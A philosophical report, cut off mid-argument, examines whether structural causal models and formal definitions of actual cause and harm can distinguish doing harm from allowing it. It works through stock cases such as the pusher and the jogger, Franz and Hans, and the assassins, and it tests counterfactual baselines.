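# Whether structural causal models can capture the moral difference between doing and allowing harm

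## The distinction, the models and three tests

An agent who could have avoided a harm does harm if she brings it about and allows harm if she fails to stop it. Suppose a man pushes a stranger who can't swim into a pond, and the stranger drowns. Suppose also that a jogger sees another man who can't swim drowning in a pond and could pull him out, but keeps running. Both victims die, and both would have lived if the pusher and the jogger had acted differently. Yet most people judge the two agents differently, and *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo 2024) treats the pair as about as clear as such cases get.

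Much of practical ethics depends on whether the difference between doing and allowing harm matters morally. If it does not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, or to bombing civilians where the bombing would lower the total number of deaths. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, accept that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, but nearly all their opponents disagree.

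Computer scientists have begun to define harm formally, using mathematical models of what depends on what. Can such a model capture the difference between the pusher and the jogger, or does it only record a judgment someone has already made about them?

### The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing

The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing holds that, other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Woollard gives an example in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. A mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, her two passengers will die. It seems permissible to drive on. Now suppose that the boulder is blocking her road, and she can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it towards the trapped man. She would still be saving two people while one dies, but pushing the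 boulder seems wrong. On these judgements, doing harm is harder to justify in the sense that saving two lives is enough to justify letting the man die but not killing him.

The Doctrine is easy to mistake for a claim about blame. In a much-discussed 1975 attack on it, James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bathtub. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Most people struggle to see any moral difference between Smith and Jones, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

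The philosopher Warren Quinn thought that examples like this one do not bear on the thesis he defends in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), which is about justification. He illustrates the point with unauthorized entry into a home. You have a right against the police entering your home without permission, and another against ordinary citizens doing so. The right against the police is easier to override, since the police more often have a good enough reason to enter. But when the police break in with no good reason, their conduct is if anything worse than a private intruder's. On Quinn's view, blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how strong a reason would have been needed to override the right.

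Smith and Jones have no justification, so their story cannot show how much justification each would have needed. Similarly, a jogger who runs past the pond because he hates the drowning man may deserve as much blame as the pusher, even if the Doctrine is true. The Doctrine implies that some reasons good enough for running past, such as two other people drowning further along the path, would not be good enough for pushing someone in. How harshly people condemn Smith and Jones is therefore poor evidence for or against the Doctrine.

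Colombo divides the philosophical debate into two questions: where the line between doing and allowing runs, and whether it matters morally. Quinn draws a line and defends its importance. Jonathan Bennett drew one with unusual care, but in *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983) he cannot imagine anyone who clearly understood it giving it moral weight. He does admit that a reason for doubt has turned up. In *The Doing/Allowing Distinction*, Colombo (2018) set out to settle where the line runs before asking whether it matters, but found that the most promising descriptive accounts already included moral considerations. If she is right, nobody can fully describe the distinction without making some moral judgments.

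### Distinctions that travel with it

People confuse the difference between doing and allowing with other differences that tend to accompany it, including differences in intention and probability. A driver who runs over a pedestrian without noticing her has killed her without intending to, while someone who lets a child drown to inherit his fortune intends the death but doesn't kill him. A poisoner whose small doses had a 20% chance of failing still kills her victim, while the only person able to water a plant can guarantee its death by leaving it dry. Both pairs of examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

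Ease of avoidance is easier to confuse with the distinction between doing and allowing, because the two often coincide. In Bennett's example, a gate at a railway crossing may be open because somebody opened it, or because somebody who could have closed it did not. Closing a gate can require a sprint, a struggle with something heavy, or giving up whatever else one was doing, while not opening one rarely requires any effort or sacrifice. But if the gate closes at the flip of a switch, closing it is no harder than refraining from opening it. And sometimes it is hard not to kill, as for a driver whose brakes have failed and who must cling to a tree to keep his light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian.

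The same is true of knowledge. Bennett imagines a woman who dies in a fire and who would have lived if anyone had telephoned at midnight and woken her. Countless people could have called, but none of them had any reason to. Such differences may explain why typical allowings seem less bad than typical doings. The Doctrine is about any difference that remains when these factors are equal.

The distinction between action and inaction is the hardest to separate from the distinction between doing and allowing, and not everyone agrees that they should be separated. Philippa Foot, whose work began the modern debate, pointed out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Conversely, a benefactor might let a starving child die by ringing her attorney to cancel a direct debit, which is certainly an action. Philosophers dispute both examples.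 Quinn bases his account of doing and allowing on action and inaction, whereas Woollard thinks the two distinctions are separate and both matter morally. The dispute matters for formal models because a modeller can easily define a variable that is 1 if an agent acts and 0 if she does not, but it is much less obvious that this variable records whether she does harm or allows it.

### Structural causal models

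A structural causal model is a mathematical model for working out what would have happened if things had been different. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists developed these models to study causal structure and make predictions, and philosophers of causation later adopted them. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use them to define harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Each variable in their models has a range of possible values. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables. Every other variable is endogenous, meaning that an equation computes its value from those of other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Given a context, the equations determine the values of all the endogenous variables, provided that no variable depends on itself, even indirectly through other variables.

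Here is the pusher's case as a model. Let *P* be 1 if he pushes and 0 if he does not. Let *D* be 1 if the stranger drowns and 0 if he does not. An exogenous variable *U* stands for whatever in the background decides whether the push happens. There are two equations:

*P* := *U*

*D* := *P*

The sign := has a direction. McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that such an equation gives the result of changing a variable on its right, but no information about the effects of changing the variable on its left.

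In the actual context, *U* = 1, so *P* = 1 and *D* = 1, which means he pushes and the stranger drowns. To work out what would have happened had he not pushed, the modeller uses an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its equation and recomputes whatever depends on it. Here the modeller replaces *P* := *U* with *P* = 0 and keeps *U* = 1 and *D* := *P*. Now *D* = 0, so had he not pushed, the stranger would not have drowned.

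*U* stays at 1 throughout. The intervention just prevents the push, and the model doesn't explain why the man held back. But intervening on the drowning by setting *D* to 0, as if a passer-by had pulled the stranger out, leaves *P* at 1, as it should, since a rescue does not undo a push.

The equation *D* := *P* also leaves some facts implicit. It is correct for this pond only because the stranger cannot swim and nobody else is near. A modeller could make the ability to swim explicit by adding a variable *S*, equal to 1 if the stranger can swim and 0 otherwise, and writing *D* := *P* × (1 − *S*). If *S* = 0, *D* still equals *P*, but if *S* = 1, *D* is 0 and the stranger survives the push. The modeller chooses which facts to represent as variables and which to leave implicit in the equations.

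The letters have no meaning of their own, so the same two equations could describe a switch and a lamp. A model describes the world only once somebody assigns real events or properties to the values of its variables, and McDonald reports that philosophers have no agreed method for doing this. Everyone accepts some basic rules: the values of a variable must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and different variables must stand for distinct things.

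To get from dependence to harm, Beckers and colleagues add a definition of actual cause and a baseline. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion, and a baseline is the state of affairs against which one measures how someone has fared. Colombo illustrates baselines with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease threatens 600 people and a vaccination programme would leave 200 of them alive. The same outcome is a gain of 200 lives if the baseline is that everyone dies, and a loss of 400 if the baseline is that everyone lives.

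In the pond cases, survival counts as 1 and drowning as 0. The pusher's victim ends at 0 but would have been at 1 had the pusher done nothing, so he is worse off by 1 against a baseline of inaction. The jogger's victim also ends at 0, but he would have been at 0 had the jogger done nothing, so he is no worse off against that baseline. If the jogger's baseline is attempting a rescue instead, his victim counts as worse off by 1, although the model's equations are unchanged.

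Beckers and colleagues define harm relative to a baseline of well-being, which they call a default utility. An event is harmful when it causes someone's outcome to fall below that baseline. They allow the default to vary with context and expect people to disagree about it. For instance, two people may differ over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life because they assume different defaults. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility a virtue, though whether it is one depends on what the definition is for.

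### What it would take to capture the distinction

Suppose a definition built on such a model counts the pusher as doing harm and the jogger as allowing it. The rest of this report uses three tests to judge whether such a definition captures the distinction.

An account passes the classification test if it sorts clear cases of doing and allowing correctly. The test comes from the first of two tasks that Woollard sets for defenders of the Doctrine, which is to analyse what makes an agent count as doing harm rather than merely allowing it. It is limited to clear cases because an account should not fail for taking a side where philosophers disagree, as they do about switching off a respirator. Even the agreed cases call for some caution, since experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people's moral appraisal of an act affects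 whether they classify it as doing or allowing.

That finding is one reason for an independence test. An account passes if we can fix its inputs without first deciding whether the case is a doing or an allowing. The test derives from Bennett's Tanner Lectures, *Morality and Consequences*. Bennett (1980) argues that a distinction meant to help with basic moral thinking must not depend on our having already done some of that thinking, so its definition should use no terms with moral content. Ordinary talk of killing and letting die fails to meet this demand. If a houseplant dies of drought, whether I killed it depends largely on whether watering it was my job. Bennett calls this dependence a "moral taint". Three years later he asked for a "thin, clean" distinction, so that moral philosophers could then examine separately how it relates to duty, knowledge and the rest.

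The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the worry most sharply. If "doing harm" partly means "behaving in the worse way", the Doctrine is trivially true by definition. That definition also misclassifies some cases, since killing in self-defence can be acceptable and letting one's own children starve is appalling.

The independence test is deliberately weaker than Bennett's demand. For example, an account might treat it as relevant who owns the lifebuoy beside the pond. Bennett would exclude ownership because it is at least partly a moral notion. But the independence test allows it, because one can find out who owns the lifebuoy without first deciding whether taking it away would be killing. The test rules out choosing the owner, or the baseline, to suit the verdict.

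An account passes the third test, the justification test, if it shows why doing harm should be harder to justify than allowing it. An account could pass the first two tests and fail this one. Suppose someone proposed that an agent does harm if the victim was dry when she arrived and allows it if he was already wet. This sorts the pond pair correctly, and anyone can check who was wet, but it gives no reason to think that pushing is harder to justify than running past. Justifying the distinction is Woollard's other task for defenders of the Doctrine, and critics such as Bennett and Shelly Kagan have pressed them hardest on it. These critics argue that no account can both match our intuitive sorting and matter morally.

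The tests are in tension. The quickest way to make the distinction morally relevant is to define it in moral terms, for example by defining doing as violating a right against interference and allowing as violating a right to help. Colombo's thesis includes the obvious objection that this gives new names to a moral ranking we already had. She requires an account to treat doing and allowing as two specific ways of causing an outcome, to accommodate disagreement and the effects of how a case is described, and to explain why the distinction is morally relevant. The last requirement is close to the justification test, but none corresponds to the independence test, and an account that accepts the judge's own expectations as inputs may well fail it.

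One can at least look for the distinction in a structural causal model's inputs, which are the variables and their values, the equations, the context, the baseline and, in some versions, labels that mark certain values as normal. Anyone can check the equation *D* := *P* against the facts about ponds and swimmers, but no such check settles whether the modeller should compare the jogger with someone who does nothing or with someone who wades in.

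## Why causal dependence does not separate doing from allowing

On the simplest account of the distinction, doing harm is causing it, while allowing harm is failing to prevent a harm one did not cause. On this view, the pusher causes a drowning and the jogger does not. If this were right, a modeller could identify who did harm by writing down the equations and applying a definition of actual cause.

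The account would also make the distinction matter a great deal, perhaps too much. Almost by definition, people are causally responsible only for what they cause. If moral responsibility requires causal responsibility, then on this account the jogger bears no responsibility for the drowning at all. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people are often responsible for what they allow, such as a child's never learning to read, and defenders of the Doctrine need not deny this.

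### Omissions as causes

On most theories of causation, the jogger's omission is a cause too. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Let *H* be 1 if the weather is hot, *W* be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and *D* be 1 if they die. Then:

*D* := *H* × (1 − *W*)

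In fact *H* = 1 and *W* = 0, so *D* = 1. The flowers would live if we intervened either to make the weather cool or to make the neighbour water them. On a simple counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first, so the heat and the neglect are both causes of the flowers' death. Later counterfactual theories are much more complicated, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, they all imply that letting someone die is a kind of causing.

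On John Mackie's theory, too, failing to prevent a harm can be a cause of it. Mackie defines a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, even if a different set could have produced the effect instead. Hot weather, dry soil and nobody watering are together enough to kill the flowers, but the heat and dry soil are not enough without the neighbour's neglect. That neglect is therefore a cause of the flowers' death, even though a hungry goat could also have killed them.

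Agreement on this point crosses the moral divide: Bennett, Kagan and Quinn all argue that allowing harm involves causing it.

Still, some philosophers disagree, and Halpern and Hitchcock sort the views in the literature into four groups. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions like the neighbour's are genuine causes, while Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status. Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether watering the flowers was the neighbour's job.

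All four views are compatible with the equation above, so it does not settle which is right. Each also creates a difficulty for explaining doing as causing. If omissions are causes, the neighbour's neglect killed the flowers, and so did that of everyone else on the street. If the answer depends on the neighbour's duties, we have to know what she owed the homeowner before we can say what she caused. Denying that omissions are causes gives the right verdict, but it requires a way to tell omissions from actions, and Halpern and Hitchcock point out that this distinction is not always clear. For example, when an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, we could describe this as something she does or as an absence of breathing.

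Physical theories of causation seem to separate doing from allowing more clearly. On a transfer view, one object causes a change in another by passing energy or momentum to it where they touch. The pusher's hands pass momentum to the stranger, whereas nothing passes from the jogger to the drowning man, so only the pusher causes a death. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the moral argument then fails. If causing means making a difference, the claim that we are not responsible for what we do not cause is close to the familiar idea that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. On a transfer view, the jogger does not cause the drowning but could easily have prevented it, so it is no longer clear why not causing it should excuse him.

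Some fairly clear cases of doing harm are also hard to explain on transfer views. Someone who seals the air vents of an occupied room kills the person inside, but she transfers energy to the vent covers, not to the victim.

Another way to save the account is to use "cause" more narrowly. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, separates causing as difference-making from causing as doing. Suppose a doctor properly writes a do-not-resuscitate order for a patient who could have been saved. Her order makes the difference between life and death, yet nobody thinks she has broken the rule against causing patients' deaths. A doctor who is plugging a man's bullet wounds with her fingers, and removes them because he demands that she stop touching him, has not broken it either. Bronner concludes that the rule concerns causing as doing, and that someone causes a death in this sense if and only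 if their involvement "falls on the 'doing' side of the doing/allowing distinction".

The rule may well mean that, and Bronner needs nothing more. But his narrow sense of "cause" cannot be used to distinguish doing from allowing, because applying it requires having already distinguished them, so it would fail the independence test as an account of doing.

### A more careful definition of cause

Simple dependence has another defect, which has nothing to do with omissions: it misses causes when a backup is standing by. Formal work on harm therefore uses something more careful. The definition that Beckers and colleagues adopt comes from one of them, Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and revises two earlier versions by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Given a model and a context, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

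- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and the outcome both actually occur.
- **AC2.** There is another value *x′* of *X*, and a set of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not occur if an intervention set *X* to *x′* while holding every variable in the set at its actual value.
- **AC3.** *X* is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is needed because *X* can stand for several variables at once. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC1 is obvious, and nearly all of the definition's substance is in AC2. When the set of frozen variables is empty, AC2 is the old test of whether the outcome would have occurred but for the cause. AC2 extends that test by allowing other facts to be frozen.

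The word "actual" in AC2 keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause in Halpern's example, where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Earlier versions of the definition established that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown. But one could equally suppose that Suzy had not thrown and so make Billy's throw a cause, and those versions needed a further clause to block this. The modified version lets one hold fixed only what actually happened, and Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If one holds that fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Holding actual facts fixed never makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw.

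Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that his definition of causation is the right one, but he hopes to show that it is useful.

He proves that anything that passes the simple but-for test is an actual cause on all three versions. For the modified version, the proof only requires leaving the set of frozen variables empty. We therefore can't exclude the jogger by adopting a better definition of cause. If the jogger had stopped, the man would have lived, so the jogger's running past is an actual cause of the drowning. Beckers and colleagues welcome this consequence because they want to allow that someone can cause harm by failing to water a neighbour's plants after promising to do so.

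### Killers with backups

The definition earns its keep in cases of preemption, where one cause produces a harm and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Frances Howard-Snyder supplies a grim example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. Had Franz stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the torturing in the same way and at the same time. Let *F* be 1 if Franz tortures the victim, *H* be 1 if Hans does, and *D* be 1 if the victim dies:

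*H* := 1 − *F*

*D* := max(*F*, *H*)

The second equation makes *D* equal to the larger of *F* and *H*, so either man's action is enough to kill the victim. The actual values are *F* = 1, *H* = 0 and *D* = 1. If *F* were 0, Hans would step in, making *H* = 1, and *D* would still be 1. The death therefore does not depend on Franz's action, even though Franz clearly killed the victim.

AC2 correctly counts Franz's torturing the victim as an actual cause of the death. Hans did not in fact torture anyone, so the modeller may hold *H* at 0, and setting *F* to 0 then makes *D* equal to 0.

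Howard-Snyder's other example has more moving parts. An assassin, A. Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this. He could turn his gun on Baxter instead, but he suppresses the thought and shoots Victor, who dies instantly. Let *S* be 1 if Sassan shoots Victor, *R* be 1 if Baxter is ready, *B* be 1 if Baxter shoots, and *D* be 1 if Victor dies:

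*B* := *R* × (1 − *S*)

*D* := max(*S*, *B*)

Halpern and Hitchcock give these equations for a poisoner with a backup. If Sassan doesn't shoot, Baxter does, and Victor dies anyway. But Baxter did not actually shoot, and if we hold *B* at 0 and set *S* to 0, Victor lives, so Sassan's shot is a cause of his death. Baxter's readiness is not a cause, because setting *R* to 0 leaves Sassan shooting, and Victor dies whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

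This model leaves out Sassan's option of shooting Baxter. If the modeller adds it as a third value of *S*, there is an alternative in which Victor survives without anyone's freezing anything, and AC2 needs only one such alternative. Sassan counts as a cause either way. (Howard-Snyder aimed the case at Bennett, for whom it matters how many of the alternatives end in death, and Bennett replied by asking exactly when Victor would have died.)

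If we ask only whether the victim would have lived had the agent held back, we must conclude that Franz did not cause the death. The formalism improves on this test because its definition identifies exactly which fact the test omits. The definition can therefore count killers as causes even when a backup would have killed the victim anyway, but it also counts the jogger as a cause.

In some cases omissions qualify as causes more easily than pushes do. Suppose two men push the stranger into the pond at the same moment, and either push would have been enough. On Halpern's definition, the two pushes together are a cause, and each push is only part of it. Now suppose two joggers run past a drowning man whom either could have pulled out alone. He would have lived if either had stopped, so each omission is a cause in its own right. Halpern accepts that what people ordinarily call causes are often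 only parts of causes on his definition, so each push can still count as a cause in the ordinary sense. But being a full cause does not line up with doing harm, since the joggers' omissions are full causes and the pushes are not.

### Two ponds, one model

The definition can't be revised to exclude omissions if it still uses only the equations and the actual values of the variables.

The pusher's model is *D* := *P*, with *P* = 1. For the jogger, let *R* be 1 if he rescues the man and 0 if he does not. The man drowns unless the jogger rescues him, so *D* := 1 − *R*, with *R* = 0. We can instead use the variable *N* = 1 − *R*, which is 1 when the jogger does *not* rescue the man. The jogger's model is then *D* := *N*, with *N* = 1, which is the pusher's model with the variable renamed.

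Two models are isomorphic if renaming the variables and values of one makes it identical to the other. A definition that uses only a model's equations and actual values, and ignores names, must classify isomorphic models the same way. Because the models of the pusher and the jogger are isomorphic, such a definition will classify both as doing harm or both as allowing it, and so fail the classification test, which requires one of each.

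The mathematics does not require 1 to stand for an event and 0 for an absence; modellers do this by habit. A good modeller may prefer *R* to *N* because a rescue is an event and the absence of a rescue is not. But she must already know which value of *R* is the absence, and she learned this from thinking about cases involving ponds and joggers, not from the equation.

Both men could be at the same pond. One pushes the stranger in, and the other, the jogger, sees this and runs on. The stranger drowns (*D*) if the first man pushes him (*P*) and the jogger does not rescue him (*N*), so *D* := *P* × *N*. Swapping *P* and *N* leaves the equation unchanged. It has the same form as the flower equation, with the push in place of the hot weather and the jogger in place of the neighbour.

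A better reply is that these models are too crude. Real cases of allowing harm involve a threat that is already under way, and a model with so few variables may leave this out. So let *W* be 1 if the man is already in the water:

*D* := *W* × *N*

He drowns if he is in the water and the jogger does not rescue him. But now consider a woman standing at the edge of a cliff. Let *W* be 1 if she is at the edge, *P* be 1 if somebody pushes her, and *D* be 1 if she dies:

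*D* := *W* × *P*

The woman dies if she is at the edge and somebody pushes her, so the forms of the two cases match again. Adding intermediate steps does not separate the cases either. The push makes the woman lose her footing, so she falls and dies. Without a rescue, no hand reaches the man, so he stays underwater and dies. Both chains have the same number of links, and each link depends on the one before it in the same way.

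For each of these forms of allowing, some doing has the same form, so the form cannot be what makes a case an allowing. We can still distinguish this particular jogger from that particular pusher by adding enough detail, since their stories differ in many ways.

Franz's equations also fit a case in which a man watches a swimmer drown and never tries to help. Had he tried, someone who wanted the swimmer dead would have held him back. Let *N* be 1 if he does not try, *H* be 1 if the other person holds him back, and *D* be 1 if the swimmer drowns. Then *H* := 1 − *N* and *D* := max(*N*, *H*), as in Franz's case. If we hold fixed the fact that nobody restrained him, his failure to try is an actual cause of the drowning. Franz clearly kills, but it is doubtful that this man even let the swimmer die, since he could not have saved him.

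### Hall's argument

Philosophers of causation encountered isomorphic models while working on other problems. In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), Ned Hall argued that situations with isomorphic models can call for different causal verdicts. If he is right, we can't work out even what caused what from the equations alone.

Halpern and Hitchcock give an example of what Hall calls a short circuit. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in their client's drink, and the second adds the poison only once he is sure that the antidote is in. The client drinks the harmless mixture and lives. Most people think the antidote did not cause him to survive, since without it there would have been no poison.

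Let *A* be 1 if the first bodyguard adds the antidote, *Q* be 1 if the drink contains *no* poison, and *V* be 1 if the client lives:

*Q* := 1 − *A*

*V* := max(*A*, *Q*)

These equations are the same as Franz's, and *A*, *Q* and *V* have the same actual values as *F*, *H* and *D*. If we hold fixed that the poison is in the drink, the client would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival for the same reason that Franz counts as a cause of the death. Any definition that uses only the equations and gets Franz right will get the antidote wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock conceded in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that a definition of actual cause must use more than the structural equations.

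Hall's remedy was to distinguish default states from deviant ones. This might help because we show that Franz killed the victim by holding fixed that Hans is not torturing anybody, which is normal, whereas to show that the antidote saved the client we have to leave poison in a drink that no longer contains an antidote, which is abnormal.

Some philosophers resist adding normality to a theory of causation. McDonald reports objections that doing so is untenable and psychologically implausible, and that it fails to solve the problem. She and others would prefer stricter rules about which models are fit to represent a situation. Such rules may well handle the bodyguard case, but it is less clear that they would separate the two pond cases, where *D* := *P* and *D* := *N* both seem accurate as far as they go.

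The argument from the pond cases also holds if Hall is wrong. Someone who thinks that the push and the failure to rescue are both causes will accept the causal verdicts, but she still needs to explain why one man did harm and the other allowed it.

### Ways to break the tie

A model that distinguishes the pusher from the jogger needs something besides two-valued variables, equations and actual values. The modeller could, for example, label the causal links, marking the one from push to drowning as transferring momentum and leaving the one from non-rescue to drowning unmarked. Omissions could still be causes, because a transfer view would be used to label links rather than to define causation. The case of the person sealing the vents would still be a problem, so some other label may be needed.

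Another option, which formalises Bennett's idea, is to replace "pushes or does not" with a longer list of things the agent could have done. Suppose each man has ten options. The pusher's victim dies on one of them, and the jogger's victim dies on nine. Renaming the options can't change these counts, so the two models differ in form. But the counts depend on how the modeller divides the options. If the modeller divides "rescues him" into nine kinds of rescue, the jogger has nine options on which his victim dies and nine on which his victim lives.

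The modeller could also mark one value of each variable as the default. If not pushing and not rescuing are both defaults, the pusher has departed from the default and the jogger has not. This distinguishes the two cases, but the modeller still needs a basis for choosing the defaults. Halpern and Hitchcock replace simple defaults with a ranking of whole situations by how normal they are, and they show that a suitable ranking will reproduce the view of any of the four camps on omissions. If not acting is always more normal than acting, omissions are never causes. If normality follows people's obligations, the neighbour who promised to water the flowers is a cause, while the others on the street are not. This flexibility suits their aim of representing disagreements about causation rather than settling them, but it doesn't help determine which camp is right.

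Halpern and Hitchcock also notice that a norm can serve as an input only if we can tell who broke it without first knowing who caused the outcome. A workplace rule about who may take the pens meets this condition, because we can tell who broke it without knowing who caused the resulting shortage. A rule against causing problems does not, and neither does a rule against doing harm if the point of the model is to find out who did harm. Marking inaction seems safer, since we can usually tell whether someone did nothing without first deciding whether he killed anyone.

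## What would have happened had the agent done nothing

A modeller can use inaction as the point of comparison, so that an agent allows a harm if it would have happened even had she done nothing, and does harm otherwise. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* groups several philosophers' accounts that share this structure. They differ over whether to imagine away the agent's existence, her presence or her ability to act.

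In a structural causal model, each version of the test is an intervention. The modeller sets the agent's behaviour to whatever value stands for doing nothing, recomputes the rest of the model and checks whether the victim still dies. Doing nothing is *P* = 0 for the pusher but *N* = 1 for the jogger. This difference distinguishes their two models, and by this test only the pusher does harm.

The test works only if the modeller can say which value stands for doing nothing. This is easy in the pond cases, but in other cases the different versions of the test disagree.

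### Removing the agent

In the simplest version, which Kagan considered, we ask whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. Kagan also gave a counterexample. A prince wastes his inheritance and has to ask his elder brother, now king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves to death. The king only allows this death. But if the king had never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and had plenty to eat.

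Let *E* be 1 if the elder brother exists, *T* be 1 if the younger inherits the throne, *F* be 1 if the elder feeds him, and *D* be 1 if the younger starves:

*T* := 1 − *E*

*D* := (1 − *T*) × (1 − *F*)

In the actual case, *E* = 1, *T* = 0 and *F* = 0, so *D* = 1. If we set *E* to 0, *F* stays at 0, since someone who does not exist cannot feed anyone, but *T* becomes 1 and *D* becomes 0. The test therefore counts the king as doing harm. The intervention comes too early in the causal chain, because it removes everything that depended on the elder brother's existence, including the succession.

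A modeller could hold *T* at 0 and get the right verdict, but she would need a reason for holding the succession fixed. She might say that what matters is whether the king is there when his brother comes begging. In this second version of the test, we imagine that the king is away on a long hunting trip. His brother still starves, so the king counts as allowing the harm.

But the agent's absence can also have side effects. Suppose a weak swimmer wades into a pond only because he sees a friend reading on the bank and assumes she will help if he gets into trouble. She has promised nothing, and when he starts to drown, she goes on reading. She seems to let him drown, but he would have stayed on dry land if she had been elsewhere, so the test counts her as doing harm. The test makes the opposite mistake about killers with backups, such as Franz. His victim would have died without him, so the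 test doesn't count him as doing harm.

### Suspending her agency

The philosopher Alan Donagan kept the agent in the situation and asked what would have happened had she abstained from "intervening in the course of nature". It isn't obvious what we should imagine here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the agent might be asleep, in a trance or otherwise unable to exercise her agency. Colombo takes Donagan to mean that she does not act or move at the relevant moment. Both readings correctly classify the friend on the bank as allowing harm, because the swimmer is already in the water and drowns whether the friend falls asleep or sits still.

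One of Bennett's examples shows that these readings describe different interventions. An alarm will go off if Henry pushes a button, which takes a fairly specific movement. Henry has a muscular spasm that he can barely control and that would jerk his hand into the button. He controls it, and the alarm stays silent. Let *M* be 1 if the spasm begins, *C* be 1 if Henry controls it, and *A* be 1 if the alarm sounds:

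*A* := *M* × (1 − *C*)

If doing nothing means keeping still, the alarm is silent in the comparison case too, so Henry merely let it stay silent. If doing nothing means losing his agency, *C* becomes 0 and the alarm sounds (*A* = 1), so Henry counts as having kept it silent. Bennett, who reads Donagan in the second way, thinks this is wrong. Intuitively, Henry just refrained from setting the alarm off.

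If we compare what the agent does with what would have happened had he kept still, nobody can ever do harm by keeping still, because the two cases are then the same. Bennett also has a counterexample to this baseline. Agent is sitting on Patient's chest. Any movement would relieve the pressure enough for her to breathe, but he stays still and she suffocates. He seems to kill her. Supposing instead that his agency was suspended also gives the wrong verdict, because an unconscious man on her chest would have suffocated her too. To count Agent as doing harm, we have to compare what happened with a case in which he isn't there.

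Here are the verdicts of all four versions, treating the alarm's silence as if it were a harm:

| Case | Agent keeps still | Agent loses agency | Agent is absent | Agent never existed | Intuitive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King refuses his brother food | Allows | Allows | Allows | Does | Allows |
| Friend on the bank goes on reading | Allows | Allows | Does | Does | Allows |
| Henry controls his spasm | Allows | Does | Allows | Allows | Allows |
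| Agent stays on Patient's chest | Allows | Allows | Does | Does | Does |

No version matches the intuitive verdicts in all four cases. A modeller could match them by using a different version for each case, but choosing the baseline to suit the verdict fails the independence test.

Kagan considered one more refinement, which avoids having to define inaction. We could ask whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had not reacted as she did. Suppose a bystander watches Maude drown. The bystander's reaction was to refuse to save her, and without that refusal Maude would have lived, so on this test the bystander does harm. The jogger does harm too, because removing his reaction means setting *N* to 0, which is a rescue. This is the test of whether the harm would have occurred but for the agent's behaviour, and Kagan concluded that it makes the distinction between doing and allowing disappear.

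The philosopher Frances Kamm is more confident that the distinction has a correct baseline. She argues that the baseline is whatever would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where more than one cause would have sufficed for the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colombo replies that this confidence depends on having already accepted a particular account of doing and allowing. Henry's case supports Colombo, because it is as hard to say whether he intervenes by controlling his spasm as it is to say whether he keeps the alarm silent or just lets it stay silent. In her thesis, Colombo concludes that counterfactual accounts cannot avoid appealing to some idea of the normal course of events.

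### Testing the behaviour instead of the harm

Woollard traces many of these counterexamples to the tests' shared assumption that an agent who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. She thinks this is false. Suppose that Baxter, the second assassin, stands behind a bulletproof shield, so that Victor will die whatever Sassan does. Sassan still does harm if he shoots Victor.

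In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, she suggests applying the counterfactual test to the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour, not to the harm. If Sassan had never existed, it would not have been true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling the trigger is an action. Now suppose that Sassan could have shot Baxter but makes a daisy chain instead, and Baxter kills Victor. The relevant fact, that Sassan did not shoot Baxter, would still have been true if Sassan had never existed, so not shooting Baxter is an inaction.

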